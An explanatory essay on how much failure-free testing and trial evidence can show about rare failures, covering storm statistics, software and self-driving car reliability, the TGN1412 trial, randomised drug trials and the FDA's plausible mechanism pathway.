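Frequencies are least reliable for the rarest events. If a storm has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a 50-year record has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of not containing one. Engineers designing for such a storm have to fit a curve to smaller storms and extend it, which carries the same risk as extending a pipe-friction formula beyond its measurements.

A 50-member ensemble has the same difficulty. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, there is a 61% chance that no member will predict an event that has a 1% chance of happening. Members may also agree on a storm but underestimate its peak. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that both ECMWF ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event but underestimated the highest totals. The network underestimated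 them by more, probably in part because its grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide.

Checking forecasts of rare events takes years of data. ECMWF's new network for forecasts up to six weeks ahead gets much of its skill from atmospheric patterns that occur only a few times a year. The centre therefore left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and tested the network on those five years. Five years of data are enough to check forecasts of events that happen several times a year, but provide little evidence about how well the network would forecast a once-in-a-century storm.

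### When the old frequencies stop holding

Past statistics also mislead if the system or its use has changed. An airliner converted to fight forest fires will spend much more time flying low over hills, where the air is often rough. The original gust records may still be accurate, but they describe a different kind of flying.

ECMWF had a similar problem with AIFS ENS, which starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. When ECMWF tested the network with estimates from the upgraded version of that system, the forecasts got worse, even though only the method of estimating the atmosphere had changed. ECMWF therefore trained a new version of the network partly on the upgraded system's data and introduced both on 12 May 2026. Developers of frontier AI models face changes in both the models and their users.

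A shifting climate is a problem for the US standard for heavy rainfall, which engineers use to size drains, culverts and bridges. The current edition, Atlas 14, comes from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and gives the amount of rain to expect at a given frequency. It relies solely on historical data, as the American Society of Civil Engineers notes (ASCE, 2024), but many projects have to last 50 to 100 years in a warming climate.

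Suppose a storm large enough to overflow a drain has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Over 50 years, the chance that the drain overflows at least once is 39%. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 3% over that time, the chance of at least one overflow becomes 64%, even though the designer used the historical record correctly.

NOAA is replacing the standard with Atlas 15, which drops the assumption that extreme rainfall does not change significantly over time. ASFPM's *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* describes two volumes, planned for publication in 2026 for the lower 48 states. The first volume adjusts the current estimates for trends in past observations. The second uses climate models to project future rainfall, so engineers who use it will depend on how well those models represent storms in a climate nobody has measured yet.

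## Working out what failure-free testing can show

Engineers can count how often gusts and rainfall of each strength occur because the records contain thousands of events. A new safety system may have passed every test, leaving no failures to count, but its developers still need to know how often it might fail in use.

### Turning a clean record into a limit

Suppose every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and the result of one trial has no effect on the others. The chance of passing *n* trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3%, a run of 100 passes has a chance of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A product that passes 100 times therefore either fails less than about 3% of the time or has had luck that a worse product would get less than one time in twenty. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives the limit for any number of passes, with 95% confidence:

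failure rate < 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 59 passes in a row, the limit drops just below 5%, which is enough for a 95/95 claim like the one for reactor fuel.

The 65 F-1 engines that flew without combustion instability only slightly exceed that number, and they give an upper limit of about 4.5% on the chance of instability per engine. At that rate, about one in five launches of the Saturn V, which carried five F-1s, would have had an unstable engine. If the 703 full-thrust ground tests were also free of instability, and engineers could count repeated firings as independent trials, the limit would fall to about 0.4%. Much of the confidence in the engine had to come from the explosive charge tests, because measuring how long an engine takes to recover gives more information than recording a pass.

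### One failure in a billion hours

Under US guidance for airliners, a critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason for setting the limit so low. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

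To demonstrate the rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand would take about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. They assumed an observer who at first considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t* hours without failure, this observer should put the probability of surviving another *s* hours at *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million more.

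An observer who already thinks well of the system can conclude more, but mostly because of that opinion. In one example, an observer gives a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without failure. To reach that figure, the observer had to put the chance at 46% before the test began.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long test run to gain confidence in the repaired program.

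In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined a popular way around the problem. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in several billion hours.

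But suppose the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

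Faster testing can help if a system acts rarely and each action is short. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need little more than a year of testing to reach the expected first failure, even at a failure rate of about one in 10 billion hours. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that engineers who run many tests in simulation have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

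Aviation authorities responded by leaving numerical failure rates out of their software guidance and requiring careful development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a method's good record is weak evidence about the next product. If a method has succeeded on ten out of ten projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success on the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%.

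The record has since grown much longer. Bloomfield and Rushby noted the lack of accidents caused by failed verification, which is good evidence for these practices, at least for software like that already in service. But Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that a regulator has to decide whether a particular new airliner will be as safe as most earlier types or will be one of the rare exceptions.

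### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

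That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the developer would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence. Testing the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. A developer could show that the rate of reported injuries was no worse than that of human drivers after 3.9 million miles without an injury, but that would not establish the death rate.

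Early driving records were much too short to show whether self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none a death. The absence of deaths shows only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is over 200 times the human rate. The two injury crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 19 to 560 per 100 million miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the cars could have been considerably safer or several times more dangerous. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below about 14 times the human rate.

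A much larger fleet would finish the driving far sooner. RAND estimated that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance required to measure the death rate to within 20%. In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called this estimate "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

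Strigini replied that RAND was asking what a developer could show before cars went into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 can produce the evidence quickly, but only by exposing the public to the cars before anyone knows how safe they are. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers usually have some evidence before road testing begins. They may have run simulations, or added an emergency braking system simple enough to verify separately. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but the assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody can justify.

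Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from the assessor, then assumes the least favourable situation consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one.

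The least favourable situation has two parts. If the car meets the goal, it only just does so. If it doesn't, it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the problem as hard as possible to detect. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
2. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(*dn*), where *d* is the difference between the two death rates, or 1.08 per 100 million miles.
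3. The developer therefore needs ln(2.11)/*d*, or about 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of RAND's figure, but the two figures use different kinds of confidence. RAND's 95% is how often a test would expose a car that is too dangerous, while the Bayesian figure is the assessor's probability that the car is safe enough. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident that the car meets the goal, the required distance rises to 476 million miles.

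The evidence behind the initial 90% reduces the number of test miles needed. All 69 million miles add only five percentage points, so the test will do little to correct an assessor's excessive initial optimism.

A single death also greatly increases the mileage needed. To show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor in this example needs about 186 million miles if there are no deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises this to 3.9 billion. The assessor's statements allow that a good car might be almost perfect. A death would then be extremely unlikely, so if one occurs, it strongly suggests that the car is bad.

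Road evidence strictly applies only to the software version that did the driving, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, but developers update their software often. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The same figures apply if the car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting part of the earlier mileage after such a move, whereas existing practice often counts all or none of it.

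### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume independent trials. But a self-driving car that misjudges one junction in heavy rain may also misjudge the next, and an error that corrupts a program's memory can cause further errors.

In the extreme case, all the tests in a group pass or fail together. If 300 tests consist of 30 groups of ten near-identical tests, they then count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

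Usually the connection is weaker. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure has a probability λ of being followed immediately by another. For rare failures, their formula implies a limit of about:

3 / ((1 − λ) × *n*)

Suppose λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another, is 0.9, so failures come in runs averaging ten. A system that fails in 1% of trials then starts a run only about once in 1,000 trials, and it has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 passes is therefore 1%, ten times the 0.1% for independent trials. The limit is 0.2% if λ is 0.5 and about 9% if λ is 0.99. Engineers cannot estimate λ from a record with no failures, because they need to see how often one failure follows another. They have to use other evidence,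 such as failures in similar systems.

Salako and Zhao also found that, if an assessor has doubts about independence, further passes can eventually reduce confidence. Suppose the assessor initially thinks that a system probably fails about once in 100,000 demands. Such a system should fail several times in a million tests. If it never does, the assessor should suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checking program is missing failures. A few isolated failures can then be more reassuring than none. The problem is less severe for a system simple enough to contain no faults, because the absence of faults would also explain the clean record.

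### When the tests differ from real use

A failure-free record applies to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose a self-driving taxi completes 3,000 independent trips without a failure, 30 of them in snow. The upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% for all trips but 9.5% for snowy trips alone. If the car can fail only in snow and moves to a city where a tenth of trips are snowy, the limit for all its trips there is almost 1%. If none of the test trips had been in snow, the record would give no limit for the new city.

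The record also has to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's driving software. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor can't tell how many dangers the monitor missed. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

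Some decisions are also hard to mark as right or wrong. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the failure count depends partly on the quality of their simulation.

### The rates that different industries ask for

Engineers can avoid an impossible test by requiring less reliability from each component. Littlewood and Strigini describe UK nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its developers had worked. Engineers can test for that rate, but a plant that needs a lower failure rate must also have separate protection. The combined failure rate then depends on how often the separate systems fail together, which was also the difficulty with three versions of a program.

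The table shows how much independent, representative, failure-free testing would support each rate with 95% confidence. Because drug regulators weigh harm against benefit, they set no single acceptable rate of harm, and the drug figure is only an illustration. The car figure is the benchmark set by human drivers. The reactor figures are for a protection system failing when the plant needs it, which is much more common than an accident.

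| Product | Failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug (illustration) | 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients |
| Self-driving car, compared with human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Reactor safety software, lowest rate assumed in UK guidance | 1 failure per 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Reactor protection system, Sizewell B | 1 failure per 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
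| Reactor protection system, proposed UK EPR | 1 failure per billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| Airliner, critical system | 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

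## Approving a drug whose mechanism is unknown

A drug company often cannot explain why a medicine works, and it can rarely test the medicine on enough people to rule out an uncommon fatal reaction. Regulators still approve such medicines, relying on controlled trials and weighing the benefit against the harm they find or might have missed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision.

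### What US law requires

The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* traces the law back to 1906, when Congress banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but required no proof that a drug was safe or effective. Manufacturers have had to prove safety before selling a drug since 1938, and effectiveness since 1962. Congress added the effectiveness requirement after thalidomide, a tranquilliser sold in Europe, caused deaths and birth defects.

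Section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists seven grounds for refusing a drug:

1. The company did not test safety adequately "by all methods reasonably applicable".
2. The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe.
3. The manufacturing methods cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
4. There is too little information to judge safety.
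5. There is no substantial evidence that the drug has the effect claimed for it.
6. The application lacks required patent information.
7. The labelling is false or misleading.

None of the seven grounds for refusal mentions a drug's mechanism. Neither does the list of what an application must contain, which includes trial reports, ingredients, manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Under the first ground, reviewers could presumably ask for a study of mechanism if that were the reasonable way to investigate a suspected harm. But the law does not let them refuse a drug merely because nobody can explain how it works.

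The law defines "substantial evidence" as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the claimed effect. Reviewers judge both safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use on the label, so the label defines the drug's application domain. Approval for adults at one dose does not establish that the drug is safe for children or at twice that dose.

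If nobody knows how a drug works, US rules require its label to state this. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its label lists its mood-stabilising mechanism as unknown. The label for modafinil, which keeps people with narcolepsy awake, also lists the mechanism as unknown. The FDA approved the epilepsy drug levetiracetam in 1999. Five years later researchers identified a protein in nerve endings that it attaches to, but its label still describes the precise mechanism as unknown.

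Doctors still know a good deal about these drugs. For example, they know roughly which blood levels of lithium help and which are poisonous, and they test patients' blood because the two ranges are close together.

### Choosing the first human dose

Before testing a drug on people, a company has to test it on animals and send the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. An independent ethics board must also approve the trial.

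The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) explains how to calculate a first dose for healthy adults. Researchers find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm in animals, then convert it to a human dose. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, but toxic doses are more similar across species when measured per square metre of body surface. A rat has much more surface per kilogram than a person, so researchers divide the rat's dose per kilogram by 6.2. They then divide the result by a safety factor, normally 10.

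If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for a 60-kilogram person is:

50 / 6.2 / 10 = 0.81 mg per kg, and 0.81 × 60 ≈ 48 mg

Suppose dogs tolerate only 10 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by 1.8, the divisor for dogs, gives 5.6, compared with 8.1 from the rats. Unless the company has reason to think rats are the better guide to people, it should use the lower figure, which reduces the limit to 33 mg.

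The conversion is an empirical correlation that is not very secure. It came mainly from cancer-drug studies published in 1966 and 1970. It scales doses by body surface area, which is roughly proportional to weight raised to the power 0.67, but later analyses of the same drugs found that a power of 0.75 fitted better. For a 250-gram rat, using 0.75 would raise the limit in the example from 48 mg to about 76 mg. The FDA kept 0.67 partly because it gives a lower dose, and acknowledged that no data show the best way to convert harmless doses between species.

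The factor of 10 is a convention, like the 1.5 for aircraft structures. It has to allow for people who are more sensitive than the animals, and for harms that animals cannot report, such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor if toxicity rises steeply with the dose, if the damage is irreversible, or if no drug with the same target has been through human trials. It leaves the size of the increase to the evaluator's judgement.

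### How TGN1412 defeated the safety margin

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six received the antibody and two received a placebo. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells, and makes the cells multiply with almost none of the signal they normally need first.

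*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the company's evidence. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram a week for four weeks, and the volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times lower. For large proteins such as antibodies, the FDA's method compares doses per kilogram directly, so the usual safety factor of 10 would have allowed 5 milligrams per kilogram, 50 times what the men received.

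All six fell ill within minutes. Their T cells released huge quantities of cytokines, chemicals that cause inflammation, and several of their organs failed. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six went into intensive care and survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* notes that the two men on placebo had no similar reaction.

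TeGenero had chosen monkeys because the antibody binds to monkey CD28 about as well as to human CD28. Critics later suggested that the two proteins differed, and Attarwala repeats an estimate that the part the antibody recognises differs by up to 4%. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the whole outer part of the protein had the same sequence in 25 monkeys as in humans.

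The important difference was probably which cells carry CD28. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* points to effector memory T cells, which develop after an infection and react quickly if it returns. These cells keep CD28 in humans but lose it in macaques, the monkeys used in the tests. In laboratory experiments, they were also the main human cells that released cytokines in response to the antibody. Mice and rats would have been no better as test animals, because they live in conditions too clean for them to develop these cells. This explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which attaches to different receptors.

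A safety factor can allow for an animal that is somewhat less sensitive than a person, but it doesn't help if the animal lacks the dangerous reaction altogether. In that case, 50 milligrams per kilogram was only the highest dose anyone had tried, and a five-hundredth of it had no particular relation to the dose that would harm a human.

A calculation based on the human target would have given a warning. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly:

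C / (C + K)

C is the drug's concentration in the blood plasma, and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. A 70-kilogram man given 0.1 milligrams per kilogram receives 7 milligrams, which produces a concentration of about 19 nanomoles per litre in 2.5 litres of plasma. For TGN1412, K was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the first dose would have occupied about 91% of the receptors. To occupy only 10%, the dose would have needed to be about a hundred times smaller.

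European regulators issued new guidance in 2007. For drugs with uncertain risks, companies now also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, partly from tests on human cells, and usually base the starting dose on the lowest estimate. The European Medicines Agency's 2017 revision, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, warns that a drug may affect animals and people differently even when its targets in them closely match.

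The trial staff had also given the antibody to all six men within a short time. According to Attarwala, the sixth received it after the first had begun to react. A British expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. Investigators can take this precaution without knowing how the drug works, and it would probably have limited the injuries to one man. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) adds guidance on when to stop a trial and when to move to the next dose.

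### Randomised trials and causes nobody can explain

Drug trials use staged exposure, which means that a product reaches more people or is put to more demanding uses only after earlier, smaller groups came through safely. Under US regulations, phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and establishes which doses they tolerate. Phase 2 is used to check for signs of benefit and common side effects in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 tests the drug on several hundred to several thousand. The FDA can halt a trial at any point if the risk to participants is unreasonable.

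Phase 3 trials normally provide the main evidence that a drug works. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, states that the purpose of such trials is to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences, including natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. If doctors chose who received the drug, they might pick healthier patients, which would make a useless drug appear to save lives.

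In a randomised trial, the equivalent of a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The result cannot depend on a patient's age, genes or anything else, including factors nobody has thought to measure. The groups can therefore differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. If the difference in outcomes is much larger than that, and staff treated and assessed both groups alike, the drug is the likely cause, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

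A trial of heart drugs in the 1980s showed how far this evidence can differ from what doctors expect. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a randomised test of two such drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

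If the drugs had made no difference, each of the 89 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The drug group would then have had about 45 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of √89/2, or 4.7. The actual number was almost four standard deviations higher. The drugs were killing people, even though they suppressed the extra beats as intended.

A trial like this measures an average effect on the kind of patients who took part, at the doses and over the period tested. Applying the result to other patients requires a further reason to think they will respond the same way.

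### How many patients, and for how long

Some harms take months to appear. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study of 43 patients, lasting two to four weeks, revealed no liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail. The investigators stopped the treatment, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

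FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is the US edition of ICH E1, a guideline that Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The table shows the number of patients it recommends for each group and the 95% upper limit on the rate of any harm that no one in the group experiences. The guideline gives the 3% limit, and the others follow from the same 3/*n* rule.

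| Patients | Length of treatment | Upper limit if the harm never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in all | Any, including short-term | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| 100 | One year | 3% |

Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of appearing among 1,500 patients, but if a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have it. If it does appear in the trial, a single case may not be enough to show whether the drug caused it. Regulators therefore have to keep looking for harm after approval.

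The guideline calls for more patients if animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, or if the benefit is small. It allows fewer if the disease is rare.

Reviewers then have to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* describes the test as a satisfactory balance of benefits and risks when the drug is used as labeled. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 1,000. If it prevents 50 deaths per 1,000 patients with a certain cancer, reviewers would probably approve it. They would almost certainly refuse the same drug as a treatment for hay fever.

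### Whether medicine needs explanations

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's acceptance of unexplained treatments as a model for medical AI. Critics had argued that doctors should not rely on a program's diagnosis without an explanation for it. London replied that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain, such as lithium, and that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. He thinks verifying a result can matter more than explaining it, because theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong.

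The heart drug trial supports this view, since doctors had a persuasive explanation of why those drugs should save lives. The record of drug development also supports it. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, estimated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021) that only 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but most of the drugs that failed presumably had a plausible mechanism and encouraging animal results.

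London would restrict each program to tasks on which its accuracy has been measured. A program that is accurate at one task can be unsafe for another, as an example from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those who also had asthma were less likely to die. This was true because hospitals were giving them intensive care. The model could predict deaths under existing care, but if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died.

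Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defend a stricter standard, now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argue that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes evidence both that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs and that a mechanism connects them. A statistical association may be due to chance, bias or a third factor, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out. A mechanism alone is not enough, because another process may cancel or outweigh its effect, as apparently happened with the heart drugs.

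*Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients with bloodstream infection* (Leibovici, 2001) shows why it is hard to dismiss mechanisms entirely. Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital four to ten years earlier into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one of them. The patients in that group had shorter hospital stays, and chance would produce such a difference only about one time in a hundred. Most readers still put the result down to chance, because they know of no way a prayer could affect something that has already happened.

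Defenders of London's position can cite cases where people died because doctors demanded a mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors elsewhere rejected the practice, partly because it did not fit any accepted theory of disease.

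The two positions may conflict less than they seem to. Phyllis Illari argues in *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) that Russo and Williamson's two kinds of evidence differ in what they are evidence of, but need not come from different methods. A good trial of lithium could then supply some of each, because a large, repeatable benefit is evidence that something in the body connects the drug with recovery, even if nobody knows what. On this reading, regulators can approve lithium without violating the thesis.

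Details of the mechanism matter more when someone extends a result beyond the cases tested. Either side could cite TGN1412. The company wrongly trusted the monkey results on a mechanistic argument, that the monkeys had a matching receptor. But a fuller account of which cells carry that receptor would have shown that monkeys were the wrong animals for the test.

### When a known mechanism replaces a large trial

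Knowledge of a drug's mechanism can now reduce the amount of trial evidence the FDA requires. The agency long interpreted "investigations" in the law to mean at least two trials, although since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. US law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced in February 2026 that one trial would become the default. The confirmatory evidence can include knowledge of the mechanism, but the FDA may still ask for two trials if a treatment's mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific".

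A well-understood mechanism could stand in for a second trial if it made a drug likely enough to work before testing. Suppose a trial passes 90% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. If half of the candidates with a well-understood mechanism are effective, 97% of those that pass one trial will work. If only one candidate in twenty is effective, 65% of those that pass one trial will work, and 99% of those that pass two. The argument depends on the assumption that half of the candidates are effective, and the industry's record of failures gives little reason to assume that for drugs in general.

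The assumption is more reasonable for some genetic diseases. *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), published by OTS, a society of researchers who work on RNA and DNA drugs, links the agency's newest policy to a baby known as KJ. KJ was born with a genetic defect that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated the baby with a gene editor designed to correct KJ's own mutation. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a treatment made for one child. Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such treatments in November 2025, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2026).

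The agency's draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), followed in February. It leaves the legal standard unchanged and describes five things that a company should show:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality is clearly connected to the disease.
2. The treatment targets that abnormality or a process close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease develops without treatment.
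4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
5. Patients improve.

The untreated course of a disease, which doctors call its natural history, can take the place of a placebo group. Suppose 95% of untreated babies with a disease die before their first birthday, and three treated babies all survive. If the treatment did nothing, the chance of this would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If half of untreated babies survived, the chance would be one in eight, and three survivors would be weak evidence. The calculation assumes that the treated babies were as sick as those in the old records and received similar care apart from the treatment. A randomised trial would have addressed both assumptions by assigning babies to groups by chance and giving both groups the same other care.

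Patient groups doubt that many diseases will qualify. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that, according to some groups, few rare diseases may have a natural history documented well enough. RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program* reports that NORD, a US organisation for people with rare diseases, is sceptical that the FDA will accept natural-history records when a treatment's benefit is not obvious.

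The draft guidance relies on mechanism most heavily for patients whose mutations no trial has covered. The gene editors it describes contain a strand of RNA that guides them to one place in the DNA. A company that has approval for several mutations in a gene could change this guide to treat another mutation in the same gene. The FDA would want laboratory evidence that the new version edits the right place, and a search for unintended edits elsewhere, but it would not necessarily require another clinical trial. It would be predicting how the treatment will work in untested patients from how the editor's parts work, which is credible because RNA pairs with DNA by the same rules for every mutation.

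Those rules are much better evidence that the treatment will work than that it will be safe. We cannot use them to predict how a child's immune system will react to the particles that carry the editor into the liver. Testing the treatment in a few patients is not enough to establish its safety either. If three patients receive it and none has a serious reaction, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such reactions is still 63%. Under the draft guidance, the FDA can therefore require further safety data after approval.

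## Watching a drug after release and withdrawing it

The FDA approves almost every drug knowing that wider use may reveal harms the trials missed, so approval is provisional in practice. The company must keep reporting illnesses among patients, and the agency can add warnings, restrict sales or press the company to stop selling the drug.

Trials can miss common harms as well as rare ones. According to The Hospitalist, most trials that support an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug roughly doubles the rate of heart attacks and strokes, from 0.78 to 1.5 per 100 patients a year. If 500 patients take it for six months and 500 take a placebo, about four people on the drug and two on placebo will have a heart attack or stroke. In roughly three out of ten such trials, the drug group will have no more cases than the placebo group. If the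 extra risk begins only after a year and a half, a six-month trial cannot reveal it.

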